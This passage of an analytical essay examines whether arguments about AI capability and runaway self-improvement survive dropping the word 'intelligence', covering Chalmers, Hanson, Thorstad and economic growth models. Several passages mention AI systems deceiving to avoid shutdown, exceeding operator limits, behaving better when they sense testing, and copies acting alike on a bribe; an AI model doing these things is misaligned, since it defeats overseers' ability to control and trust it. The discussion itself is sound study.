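But learning is something a machine can do, so a test of capability can include it. An examiner could require a machine to learn an unfamiliar filing system from the same two hours of instruction that a new clerk receives. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar with games by counting the moves a player needs. However, the examiner needs new tasks each time, because developers can train their machines on any task that becomes public. Chollet's definition is therefore more a reason to test machines on tasks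 they haven't seen than an argument for keeping the word "intelligence".

### Can developers leave out the harmful abilities?

Critics of the advice to say "capabilities" when discussing catastrophic risk worry that the word makes abilities sound like features that developers choose to add. If someone warns that a future system may be highly capable at deception, a listener could reasonably ask why anyone would build that in.

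One critic answered that some ways of creating capabilities are open-ended, so developers may produce the ability to deceive by accident. The reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals often call for the same means. A system might mislead people to win a contract or to avoid being switched off. The critic thought it was more natural to speak of intelligence at that point. Another critic suggested using several phrases, including "cognitive ability", which makes it clearer why planning, persuasion and deception tend to appear together. That term also excludes the strength of a robot's arm, which is a capability but isn't what worries people.

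A defender of the advice agreed that listeners might think capabilities were unrelated and easy to leave out, but said it is fairly easy to explain how deception arises as a side effect of building language models that are useful to people and good at modelling the world. She also doubted that the word "intelligence" would persuade anyone, because people who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems often also reject instrumental convergence. Others pointed out that a program could learn to use feints just by getting better at chess, and that several companies are openly trying to build systems that are good at everything.

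Her answer seems right, because a phrase like "cognitive ability" can suggest that abilities are connected but can't show that they are. The correlations between benchmarks don't show that deception is connected to other abilities either, since these studies mostly measured subjects like mathematics, programming and knowledge. The better argument for a connection is based on what an ability consists of. A system that helps people negotiate has to work out what the other side believes, and it could use the same skill to mislead them. By contrast, a developer can probably keep a building's alarm code out of a model without making the model worse at anything else.

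### Realists and pluralists

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about whether the word "intelligence" refers to anything. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the two sides realists and pluralists. Realists hold that intelligence is a single universal capacity, that science can discover it, and that people can rank different systems by how much of it they have. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each suited to a particular kind of creature in a particular environment, with no common scale.

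Desert ants illustrate the disagreement. They find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. The same method would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are a better guide. A realist says that ants and people have different approximate solutions to one problem, planning a route under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that the shared problem exists only in people's description of it.

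Each side can fit the evidence about AI into its own view:

| Evidence | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| The general factor in people | A real mental capacity | A useful summary that may not correspond to anything in the mind |
| Steady improvement as models grow | Progress towards general intelligence | Success at the benchmarks people chose |
| A new ability that appears suddenly | A real leap in reasoning | Often the effect of an arbitrary pass mark |
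| Failures at planning or common sense | Missing parts that engineers can add | Signs of a different kind of system |

Most researchers probably fall in between. Oldenburg and colleagues note that someone can believe in a single universal intelligence and still test each ability separately, because nobody yet has a good universal measure. They place Chollet's puzzles on the realist side, since he meant them to measure a general ability to solve new problems.

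Pluralism fits the uneven profiles well, but if every strategy that suits its environment counts as intelligent, then nearly every surviving species is intelligent and the word distinguishes almost nothing. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that a pluralist would do better to ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others. Under realism, the word is more informative, but realists need the general factor to reflect a real capacity, and Thomson's example shows that the correlations could exist without one.

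An experiment could provide some evidence for either side. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* proposes finding a benchmark for something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. If they did, pluralists would find it harder to dismiss the general factor as success at popular benchmarks. But outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks would be unusual for the models.

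## Can the case for runaway self-improvement be made without the word?

The classic statement of the argument for an intelligence explosion hardly needs the word "intelligence", though the idea seems to depend heavily on it. So the argument may not fail even if pluralists are right that there is no single thing for each generation of machines to have more of.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would follow and leave people far behind.

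Despite the name, Good's definition is already a capability criterion. An examiner could compare the machine's work with that of the best mathematicians, composers and engineers without defining intelligence. Good's definition is also far more demanding than the regular-person criterion, which a machine could meet without being able to design anything.

Good compares the machine with any one person, but large teams design today's AI systems. A machine slightly better than the best engineer at every task might still achieve less than a whole company. The requirement to "far surpass" people makes this less likely, but Good does not say how far is enough. He also gives little argument for why one better machine would lead to a long series of them. An ultraintelligent machine might design a better successor that finds almost nothing left to improve.

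### Chalmers's argument with and without intelligence

Chalmers tries to spell out what would keep the series going. He assumes that people can measure intelligence and compare it between systems. He expects a machine as intelligent as an average person within centuries. Developers will then improve the method that produced it, and so build a machine more intelligent than anyone. That machine will design a more intelligent one, and so on, until machines are as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

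In this version, people get from an average machine to an exceptional one. Chalmers thinks they will manage it because developers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. He accepts that some methods don't extend this way. For example, if engineers copied a human brain into a computer neuron by neuron, a more accurate copy wouldn't be any cleverer.

For readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing, Chalmers then restates the argument in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaces intelligence with two capacities, G and H. G is a self-amplifying capacity, meaning that more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to build systems that have it. H is any ability that people care about, such as doing science or making weapons. He makes three claims:

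- There is a self-amplifying capacity G.
- People can build systems with more G than they have themselves.
- Large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H.

If all three are true, G will grow enormously over the generations and H will grow with it, unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers calls such obstacles defeaters, and they include wars, shortages and a decision not to build the next machine.

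In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability, which could be finding mistakes in proofs. He thinks it is reasonable to suppose that people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that this program could write an even better one. If the ability to find mistakes in proofs rises with programming ability, both will increase greatly. Someone who thinks "intelligence" refers to nothing can still accept or reject each of these claims.

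The claim about H makes explicit an assumption that used to go unnoticed in the word "intelligence". People who call a brilliant programming machine intelligent may readily assume that it could also cure diseases or win wars. Without the word, they have to argue for each of these separately. Chalmers regards it as an open question whether any given ability would follow, and thinks the case is stronger for doing science than for being happy.

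He also points out that a machine needn't have H itself as long as it can build something that does. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, but their machine did. A machine that knew nothing about medicine might likewise build one that did. This makes the claim about H much easier to believe.

### The argument in symbols

Chalmers ends the section with a formal version. Let G(x) be a positive number that measures how much of the capacity a system x has. Let G′(x) be the highest value of G among all the systems that x could create. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if

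G′(us) > G(us)

and if, for any two systems a and b in the line of descent from us with G(a) > G(b),

G′(a) ÷ G′(b) ≥ G(a) ÷ G(b)

The line of descent contains only systems that have more G than their makers. The inequality between ratios expresses what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It means that a system with 10% more G than another can create systems with at least 10% more G than those the other can create.

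Suppose people score 100 for programming, and the best program they can write scores 110. The program is 1.1 times as good as they are, so the best program it can write must be at least 1.1 times as good as the best they can write. That gives a score of at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. The next program scores at least 133.1, and after n generations the score is at least

100 × 1.1ⁿ

This passes 10,000, a hundred times the human score, in the 49th generation.

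The condition on H is looser. For any level of H, however high, there has to be some level of G that guarantees it, but H may rise much more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G, and G grew by 10% each generation, H would increase a hundredfold in 73 generations.

Chalmers needs G to amplify itself only for enough generations to get far beyond people. This has to happen in only one kind of machine, so his argument still works if proportionality holds for one design and fails for all the others, as long as someone builds that design.

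### What happens if the gains shrink

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is very sensitive to proportionality. The table shows how many times its starting level an ability reaches if the first gain is 10% and later gains follow one of three patterns:

| Later gains | After 3 generations | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.33 | 2.6 | 117 |
| Nine-tenths of the previous gain | 1.30 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
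| Half of the previous gain | 1.18 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A constant gain of 10% per generation multiplies the ability by about 117 over 50 generations. If the gains halve each generation (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the ability levels off about 21% above the start. Even if each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, the ability never reaches three times its original level. After three generations, though, this slower decline in gains is hard to tell apart from constant growth, so early measurements could easily mislead people in either direction.

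In a symposium on Chalmers's paper, Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain in each generation, so the objection doesn't refute it. This reply is logically correct, but it gives no reason to believe that the gains will stay above the minimum. Chalmers acknowledged that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

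A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody that makes the thesis easier to doubt. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers answers that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that human brains can only learn so much. He thinks a defender of the original argument could say that designing AI is different. Developers can replace a machine's hardware, and nobody can replace a pupil's brain, so it may well be different, but that doesn't make the gains proportionate.

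The scale matters too. Suppose three generations of machines score 10, 100 and 1,000 on a programming test. On a logarithmic scale, they score 1, 2 and 3. The improvement from the second generation to the third is tenfold on the original scale but 50% on the logarithmic one. Chalmers accepts that almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument works can be turned into one on which it fails, and he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitions about intelligence.

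Someone who has given up the word "intelligence" can't use that restriction. They could instead count something practical, such as how many software projects of a certain size a system can finish in a month. This treats speed as part of ability, which Chalmers avoids, but anyone who wants to know when the next machine will arrive has good reason to include it.

### Is there anything to explode?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the argument loses much of its force once people notice what "intelligence" means. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagines a man who discovers the basics of a theory of betterness and uses it to improve his health, finances and work habits, and then the theory itself. After a few rounds he is so much better at business, politics and war that he can take over the world.

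Hanson argues that people who worry about an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean roughly mental betterness. Nobody worries about a runaway improvement in things generally, because there is little reason to expect a single powerful theory of how to make things better. An intelligent machine, firm or nation has many useful abilities. Making it more intelligent means improving many of them, and there is usually no quick way to do that. Hanson allows an exception where one thing is holding every ability back. For example, someone so heavily drugged that they can hardly think will improve at almost everything when the drug wears off.

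Hanson had made a similar point about cities in 2010. New York's land is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, but nobody fears that a mathematician will discover the theory of cities and use it to build one that dominates the world. Cities work well because people have got a lot of details right. In 2014 he argued that minds are similar, since brains and software both do difficult things by combining many specialised parts. A machine far better than the rest of the world at inventing things would need better versions of thousands of these parts, and he couldn't see how one small project would produce them all.

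Improvement loops are also nothing new. Toolmakers use their own tools all the time without taking over the economy. In their debate about AI, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed an imaginary firm, UberTool, which improves the tools it uses to improve its tools. Its founders tell investors that its costs will soon be low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of happening.

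He mainly argues against the idea that one machine could overtake the whole world within days or weeks. He doesn't deny that machines may eventually do nearly every mental task better than people, and has estimated that an economy run by AI might double in size every month. Chalmers's argument allows the process to take decades and doesn't require a single project to pull ahead of all the others, so the two positions are largely compatible.

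They conflict over G. Programming combines several abilities, including writing code, finding faults and deciding what is worth building. Suppose a machine becomes twice as good at writing code but no better at choosing which experiments to run. Its successor may be only slightly better, even though a coding test would show a large improvement. Chalmers can avoid the word "intelligence" by speaking of programming ability, but he still has to show that the parts of that ability improve together.

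Language models are some evidence against Hanson here. Larger models trained on more text have improved at many subjects at once, though nobody discovered a grand theory and the models were not recovering from anything like a drug. But these improvements took years and enormous amounts of computing, and developers also worked hard on particular skills. Broad improvement seems easier than Hanson suggested, but the record so far doesn't support the idea that it could happen in a week.

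### Do improvements get harder to find?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach human levels of it. He disputes that growth will continue through many orders of magnitude, as the argument requires. He considers this an extraordinary claim and thinks its defenders have offered much too little evidence for it.

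Chalmers supports proportionality mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that their design abilities differed relatively little, but that Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It is almost no evidence about whether the fortieth generation of machines will find improvements as easily as the first.

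Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of switching between intelligence and the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Tabooing a word should expose this kind of slip. For G to amplify itself, the designer and the thing designed must both have it. If G is the ability to design computers, then Turing had a great deal of it, but, as Thorstad notes, it isn't obvious that his machines had any. The example doesn't show those machines going on to design others.

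Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. People catch the easy fish early, and each later fish takes longer. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got fewer than one. He argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

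Thorstad's evidence on computer chips is less one-sided. The productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving exponentially because companies put far more people and money into the work. Thorstad says this can't continue, which seems right if the researchers are people. But developers could copy a machine that does research. If better machines supply enough extra research, progress could continue or speed up even while each discovery gets harder.

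So the outcome depends on which grows faster, the machines' ability to do research or the difficulty of the next improvement. Suppose that whenever machines double in ability, they do twice as much research per month, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, take under four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much research, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and all ten take about 113 years.

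Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and Thorstad acknowledges that several models of explosive growth already include this effect. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare how fast ideas are getting harder to find with how fast machines are getting better at research. According to *New report*, a forum post announcing Yudkowsky's paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the key question is whether gains that machines reinvest in their own thinking die out or grow explosively. The paper quotes a 2010 review by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models" of how an explosion could occur.

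Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. A machine might write the code for its successor in a second and then wait two months for the training to finish. Chip factories and power stations take even longer to build. These delays make an explosion within days hard to believe, though they need not stop improvement.

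Physical limits are a weaker objection to Chalmers. He accepts that nothing can grow forever, and argues only that people are probably nowhere near the limit. Muehlhauser (2012) likewise wrote that an explosion would require "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". An opponent would have to show that the limits would stop machines before they get that far.

Thorstad also cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains on several measures, including chess ratings and weather prediction. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. Steady gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds of winning. Because the chess result depends on the choice of scale,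 it is poor evidence that returns are diminishing.

Thorstad's warning about extrapolation is better supported. A well-known 1960 model of population growth predicted an infinite population by 2026, because growth had been speeding up for so long. Growth then slowed, and the United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. Rapid improvement in AI could slow in the same way, and the table of shrinking gains shows why the slowdown might be hard to see coming in the first few generations.

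Chalmers argues that even if proportionality fails, modest gains in ability could have much the same effect when combined with large gains in speed. His example is a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a being would be alarming even if each of its thoughts was no cleverer than theirs. But this is a different argument, and its defenders would have to explain why hardware, electricity and experiments wouldn't limit the being's speed.

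### What this means for the regular-person criterion

A machine that could do exactly what Carol the bus driver can do would help its developers build the next machine about as much as Carol would, so meeting the regular-person criterion doesn't start the self-improvement loop. In Chalmers's original argument, the developers have to improve the machine further before it can contribute.

A million copies of the machine wouldn't obviously help, since a million Carols couldn't design an AI system either. Copying would help a great deal if the machine were a researcher. A participant in the thread under XiXi's post estimated that 25 years of care and education produce a competent researcher about one time in forty, whereas people could copy a machine researcher cheaply. The same participant wondered how much human innovation depends on researchers having different educations. A thousand identical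 machines might all overlook the same idea.

The answer changes if the criterion includes everything that people could learn to do. A machine that met this criterion might be able to learn AI engineering, as some ordinary people could, and its developers would need to train it only once, because they could then copy it. An examiner who tests only what people can do today would miss this possibility.

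A machine could also start improving itself while still falling far short of the criterion, for example while unable to follow a joke or plan a birthday party. The participant who singled out self-design in the 2011 thread had allowed for this. According to another comment, a machine could even start out much worse than people in most areas, provided someone had designed it for open-ended self-improvement. It would need access to the details of its own construction and a design it could understand well enough to improve.

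Chalmers agrees that the path needn't begin at human level, but he is cautious about whether any system below that level could follow it. A human being is the clearest candidate he knows for a system that can create something more capable than itself. He mentions Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, theoretical designs for self-improving programs, but nobody had implemented one when Chalmers wrote.

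A more useful threshold for this argument would be a machine that can design its successor at least as well as the team that designed it could. This is still a criterion about what a machine can do, and people could test it by giving the machine and the team the same starting model, computing budget and three months, then comparing the resulting systems on new tasks. A pass would show that the machine could take over from its designers for one generation. The examiners would have to repeat the test with the successors to find out whether the gains were proportionate.

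Some recent writing about an intelligence explosion already starts from something a machine can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) keeps the word "intelligence" in its title, but its argument begins with AI that can accelerate research. It claims that such AI could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. People can measure whether AI is speeding up research without agreeing on what intelligence is.

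Anyone making the case for runaway self-improvement without the word "intelligence" would have to choose the measure carefully. For example, an AI model might lead almost none of a company's research in one month and a quarter of it six months later.

Such a rapid rise could bring only a modest gain in speed. Suppose the quarter refers to working time, and the model does its part instantly while everything else takes as long as before. The whole would then go only 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33, times as fast. The model would have to do half of the work for the pace to double this way. The true effect could be larger, because the model might also help with work that people lead, or smaller, because the model's part would take time and people would have to check it.

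The share also can't measure Chalmers's G, because it can never exceed 100%. A company could hand over all its research to machines and still find each improvement smaller than the last. Better evidence for proportionality would be a series of models, each speeding up work on the next by at least as large a factor as its predecessor did.

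## What else decides what happens once a machine matches a person?

In the 2011 exchange, JoshuaZ described a computer that can do everything a regular person can do. Fish replied that such things already exist and "we call them regular people". He asked whether anyone wanted to build another person in digital form, and why.

JoshuaZ said this was beside the point, because the question was what would happen if a machine had such abilities, but he still gave two uses for such a machine. People could train one machine for a task and then copy it, which would be far more efficient than training many people. They could also send machines into danger where it would be wrong to send a person. He added that sending the machine might be wrong too. Another participant took this to be a question about whether the machine was a person, which we can't answer with the regular-person criterion.

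Fish replied that people already did most of this with specialised systems, and that it was enough to make each system an expert in its own task. Building a general machine just to understand speech seemed to him like building a 747 to fly one passenger across a state. He could imagine specialised systems combining into a general one, but not a general one coming first.

Fish was right that copying doesn't require generality, since anyone can copy a chess program. But each specialised system needs its own development and testing. A care home might want help with 200 small jobs, from reordering gloves to explaining a bill to a resident's daughter. Most of these take too little time to justify a separate program. A machine that could learn each job from a short explanation would be worth having, even if a purpose-built program could do every one better. Fish's guess about the order of development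 was also wrong for language, where developers trained general models first and then adapted them to particular jobs.

JoshuaZ's machine and Fish's regular person have the same abilities, but people can copy only the machine. What they could do with the copies depends heavily on how much the copies cost.

### What a copy costs

Suppose a company has trained a machine that can do any office job an ordinary person can, and another firm has $1 million a week to spend on office work. If employees cost $30 an hour, the firm can pay about 830 people to work 40 hours each. If it can run a copy of the machine for $2 an hour, it can afford 500,000 hours, or nearly 3,000 copies working day and night. If each copy worked at a person's pace, they would do the work of 12,500 employees.

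| Price per machine hour | Hours for $1 million a week | Equivalent full-time employees |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 3,333 | 83 |
| $30 | 33,333 | 833 |
| $2 | 500,000 | 12,500 |
| $0.20 | 5,000,000 | 125,000 |

The machine has the same abilities in every row. At $300 an hour, the firm would use it only when it couldn't find a person. At 20 cents, the firm would probably run out of useful work for it, or its supplier would run out of chips. The cost of training matters much less when the machine is used this much, because the developer pays it only once. Spread over a billion hours of work, $100 million of training adds ten cents an hour.

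Speed matters separately from price. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person finishes a 40-hour job in four hours. Ten people couldn't do the same if each step of the job depended on the one before.

Copies could also share what they learn. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who expects models at human level to be able to learn on the job. Copies of one model could then learn every job in the economy and combine the lessons in that model. A machine that met the regular-person criterion would have to learn on the job, because ordinary people do. Combining the lessons would be an extra ability that no regular person has.

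### A growing supply of researchers

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case mainly on how fast the number of copies could grow. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it can run about ten times as many models of a given ability as the year before. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers of a given ability by about 25 every year.

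At that rate, it hardly matters exactly when machines match people. If AI contributes 1% as much research effort as people do this year, it will contribute about a quarter as much next year and about six times as much the year after. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for delays from experiments and equipment. That still requires growth of only about 2.5-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort.

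The tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is the weakest part of this calculation. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it partly on prices. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. By March 2025, a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04. The price of matching GPT-3.5 on that test had fallen about 500-fold, but research requires the hardest work that models can do, and the price of that work may have fallen much more slowly.

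*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks that AI can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do. It reports that estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. If only efficiency improves, a company has a huge number of machine researchers whose work is held up until people do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

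Tadepalli simulated whether AI research could keep speeding itself up without more computing power or staff, and it did in 49% of runs. The figure was 0% in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Efficiency was a tighter constraint than capability in 80% of runs. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, so 49% isn't a complete estimate. Still, the results are a reason to watch the cost of machine research at least as closely as what machines can do, and the regular-person criterion covers only the latter.

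### The last few per cent of a job

Cheap copies help much less if people still have to do part of the work. Suppose machines take over a share f of the time a job requires and do their part instantly, while people do the rest at the old speed. The job then goes

1 ÷ (1 − f)

times as fast. For a job that used to take 40 hours:

| Share automated | Human time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 hours | 2 times |
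| 90% | 4 hours | 10 times |
| 99% | 24 minutes | 100 times |
| 100% | None | No limit from human time |

Automating 99% of a job instead of 90% makes it another ten times faster, as much as automating the first 90% did. A person still has to finish the work of a machine that scores 99% on a test, even though its score is close to that of a machine that scores 100%. For jobs that regular people do, human time stops being a limit only when machines can do the whole job, which is a reason for the regular-person criterion to require every ability.

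In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) asks nearly the same question as JoshuaZ, which is what would follow if machines could perform every task a human can. He thinks economic growth may well speed up, but that "weak links", tasks that hold back everything that depends on them, will slow the change. For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

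In the slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones applied the idea to radiologists. Their number and pay have both grown since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Their job includes much besides reading scans. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job can raise the pay of whoever does the rest, while automating all of it pushes wages down.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on weak links for the whole economy. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

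(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is close to 0, extra output from one task is almost useless without more of the others. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula has the same form as the one for a single job, except that s is a share of costs, while f is a share of time.

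Jones and Tonetti apply this to cognitive work, which they take to be about a third of the US economy. Infinite productivity at all of it would raise total output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, their preferred value. Output would rise by half if σ is 0.5 and would more than triple if σ is 0.75. These figures leave out the gain from moving former cognitive workers into the remaining jobs.

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts also vary widely. If automation continues much as it has in the past, average income in 2060 will be only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060. Income stays finite if some essential tasks always need a person, such as running a kindergarten class or caring for a patient with dementia. Growth then eventually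 falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary and describe a measurement behind them as "heroic". They made it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year.

### Can growth explode before the last task falls?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a very different result. In one simulation, machines take over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks exist, but find that these don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

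The formula for a single job shows how this is possible. If people always have to do 1% of the work, the job can never go more than 100 times as fast. But if people start by doing all the work and the share they have to do halves every year, the speed-up doubles every year. After ten years, people do about 0.1% of the work and the job goes about 1,000 times as fast, although machines still can't do all of it. Jones and Tonetti's model also allows growth to explode when the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks, and past automation is an uncertain guide to that.

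MacAskill and Moorhouse add that overall progress is an average across fields, so the slowest field doesn't determine the overall rate. They argue that even with no progress in medicine, a decade could contain a century's worth of progress if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology moved fast enough. This seems right for fields that don't depend on one another, but it doesn't apply to the steps of a single project. A new drug needs both a promising molecule and a trial in patients, and finding more molecules won't shorten the trial.

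If machines could also do physical work, they could build more machines. Trammell and Korinek review the economic literature and find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even if people still did all the research. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) weigh nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast. They conclude that such growth is plausible, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, because regulation or shortages of land, energy or capital could hinder it.

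So in these models, a machine that met the full criterion could matter a great deal, provided it was cheap. Unlike JoshuaZ's wording, Jones's slides include that condition, since they concern machines that do every task "more cheaply" than people.

The full criterion matters less to someone worried about harm. Jones points out that weak links may bring the dangers sooner even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. A machine that was superhuman at software could help a criminal break into the financial system even if it couldn't run a kindergarten class.

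### How quickly would people use it?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the arrival of AGI would change very little by itself. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2025, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's makers could see at once that they had succeeded, and it soon had a huge effect on the world. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI to be as easy to recognise or to have such a huge effect so soon. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to change the economy because firms had to develop useful products, train their workers and reorganise. They expect AI to take decades too, however capable it becomes.

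They also distinguish a system's capability from its power. Capability is how well it can solve the tasks it is given, while power is how much it can change its surroundings, which depends on what people allow it to do. For example, a machine might know enough to design a large medical trial, but it couldn't replace a medical researcher unless people let it experiment on patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an improved version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that can search the web and run programs. The improved version can find any web page and download any program it needs, including a chess engine that makes it superhuman at chess. They think it could meet some definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks, partly because it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it.

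This is a good argument against treating those definitions as predictions, but it is weaker against the regular-person criterion, which the imagined machine would fail because ordinary people learn from experience. The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption starts from the same point. An electric motor couldn't help a factory owner work out where to put it, but a machine that could do everything a regular person can do could read the firm's manual, ask a colleague how the invoices work and get better over its first month. Firms regularly take on new employees without spending decades reorganising. If the machine could do what a new employee does, it would itself do much of the work of fitting in.

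Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical that AI will be a "drop-in replacement" for workers, and some obstacles would remain even if a machine could do the same work. A hospital knows who is responsible if a nurse gives the wrong dose, but it would need new rules to establish who is responsible if a machine does. Patients might also refuse to be treated by a machine. These obstacles would delay some uses much longer than others. AI companies, for example, could use a new model in their own research as soon as they had finished it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about AI self-improvement, and that self-improvement might have some sudden effects even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly.

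Even where firms adopt AI quickly, their output can grow much less than the AI's ability. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a software release, and a new model lets programmers do it three times as fast. They can then produce only about 29% more releases, because testing the software and deciding what to build take as long as before. Even if those steps also became faster, firms would still need people who wanted more software.

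Firms may not keep much of the gain either. If all competitors adopt the same tools, they may have to pass the savings on to customers, so a machine could do a lot of useful work and still add little to anyone's profits.

### What the machine tends to do

A locksmith and a burglar can open the same doors, so a homeowner can't use a lock-picking test to decide which of them to let in. The homeowner needs to know each person's disposition, which is what they tend to do when free to act, and the test measures only ability.

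The regular-person criterion makes this problem worse. Ordinary people can lie, forge a signature and take money from a till, so a machine that can do everything they can must be able to do these things too. Most people who could steal from their employer don't, but the criterion doesn't imply that the machine would show the same restraint.

A machine can have a disposition without wanting anything. If it hoards ethanol whenever supplies look uncertain, its operators need to know that before they put it in charge of a depot. That is true even if, as Fish might have objected, computers don't want anything and the hoarding just comes from a bug or a bad sensor.

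Suppose a company's tests show that a model it is about to release doesn't reliably stay within the limits its operators set. Higher scores on tests of ability wouldn't solve this problem, and the added ability might make it worse, because a more capable model can do more damage when it exceeds those limits.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have strong business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary. The company might therefore shelve the model. But a competitor in more of a hurry might release a model with the same abilities and the same fault, and both models would get the same result under the regular-person criterion.

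A machine may exceed its authorised limits because it misunderstood them, which is a failure of ability. Examiners can check for this by asking it to explain its limits before it starts. If it explains them correctly and then exceeds them, clearer instructions probably won't help.

Testing dispositions is harder than testing abilities, because fixing a boiler once shows that a machine can do it, but leaving the till alone once doesn't show that it is honest. Examiners would have to watch the machine in many situations, including some in which it had no reason to think anyone was watching. People can often tell when someone is assessing them, and many then behave better. A machine that met the criterion could presumably tell too, so good behaviour in an obvious test would be weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

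The stakes are higher when a machine can be copied. If one clerk in a hundred would take a bribe, a firm with 1,000 clerks has about ten who would, and some of the others might report them. A thousand copies of one machine would probably all respond to the same offer in much the same way, so either they would all refuse the bribe or they would all take it, with none different enough to report the others.

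### How far does the objection succeed?

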